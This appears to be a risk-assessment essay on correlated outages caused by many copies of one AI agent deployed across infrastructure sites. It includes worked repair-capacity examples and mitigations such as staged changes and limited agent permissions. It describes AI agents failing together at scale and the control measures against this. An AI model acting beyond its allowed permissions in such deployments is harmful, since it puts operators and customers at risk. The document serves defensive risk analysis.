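Suppose crews can restore 10 sites a day, and count a site as down for every day on which it starts without service. If 10 sites fail, crews restore them all on the first day, and the loss is 10 site-days. If 300 sites fail together, 300 are down on the first day, 290 on the second, and so on until the last 10 on the thirtieth:

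300 + 290 + 280 + … + 10 = 4,650 site-days

Thirty times as many failures cause 465 times the loss. If the 300 failures had occurred at a rate of 10 a day, crews would have kept up and the loss would have been only 300 site-days.

Outages that are each reversible can together cost enough to cross a threshold. If each site serves 5,000 customers and an outage costs $10 per customer-hour, a site costs $1.2 million for each day it is down. If crews can restore ten sites a day, ten failures cost $12 million, but 300 simultaneous failures cost $5.58 billion because most sites wait days for repair. About 150 simultaneous failures would pass a threshold of $1.4 billion. The same 150 failures would cost $180 million if ten happened each day, because crews could restore every site within a day.

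#### Many copies of one agent

Copies of the same AI agent are likely to fail together, because they share the same weaknesses and may all receive the same faulty update. Suppose 300 sites each use an agent with a 1 in 3,000 chance of causing an outage on any given day. If the agents fail independently, one site fails about every ten days, and the expected loss is about 0.1 site-days per day. If they are copies that always fail together, there is a 1 in 3,000 chance each day of losing 4,650 site-days. The expected loss is then 1.55 site-days per day, more than 15 times as high, even though each site's chance of an outage is the same.

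A developer who tested one copy of an AI system at one site would see only a rare, reversible outage that crews repair within a day. The result would not account for the number of copies in use.

Ordinary software can fail in the same way. Lichtenberg reports that the security specialist Yuval Itzchakov, commenting on hurried patching, called the "speed and scale of change" a source of failure in itself. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the November 2026 outages at banks and the NSA were separate, so they may not reflect one shared error. But if hundreds of companies install the same faulty patch on the same day, their systems will probably fail together.

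The repair example does not apply to every shared failure. If engineers can correct all 300 sites remotely on the first day, the loss is 300 site-days and grows only in proportion to the number of sites. Halstead and Righetti make a similar point about worms. Cleaning 100 million computers may not cost 100 times as much as cleaning a million, because technicians can use the same method each time. And once a worm has forced a company to shut down, further infections there may add little to the loss.

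This gives assessors a better reason to ask about physical damage than the usual reasons for ranking damage to equipment above loss of service. Broken equipment usually needs a crew and a spare part at each site, and both can run out. But a software fault can have the same effect if it locks engineers out and forces them to visit every site. A threat model is more useful if it estimates how many sites could fail together and how many sites per day crews could restore than if it asks only whether anything would break.

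Operators can also reduce the number of sites that fail together. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions to what its task requires and checking how failures could spread between connected systems. An operator might let the agents change settings at only 10 sites a day. If someone noticed the error on the first day and stopped the remaining changes, the loss in the example would fall from 4,650 site-days to 10. If nobody noticed, as in RECORDS, the error would still reach all 300 sites within a month.
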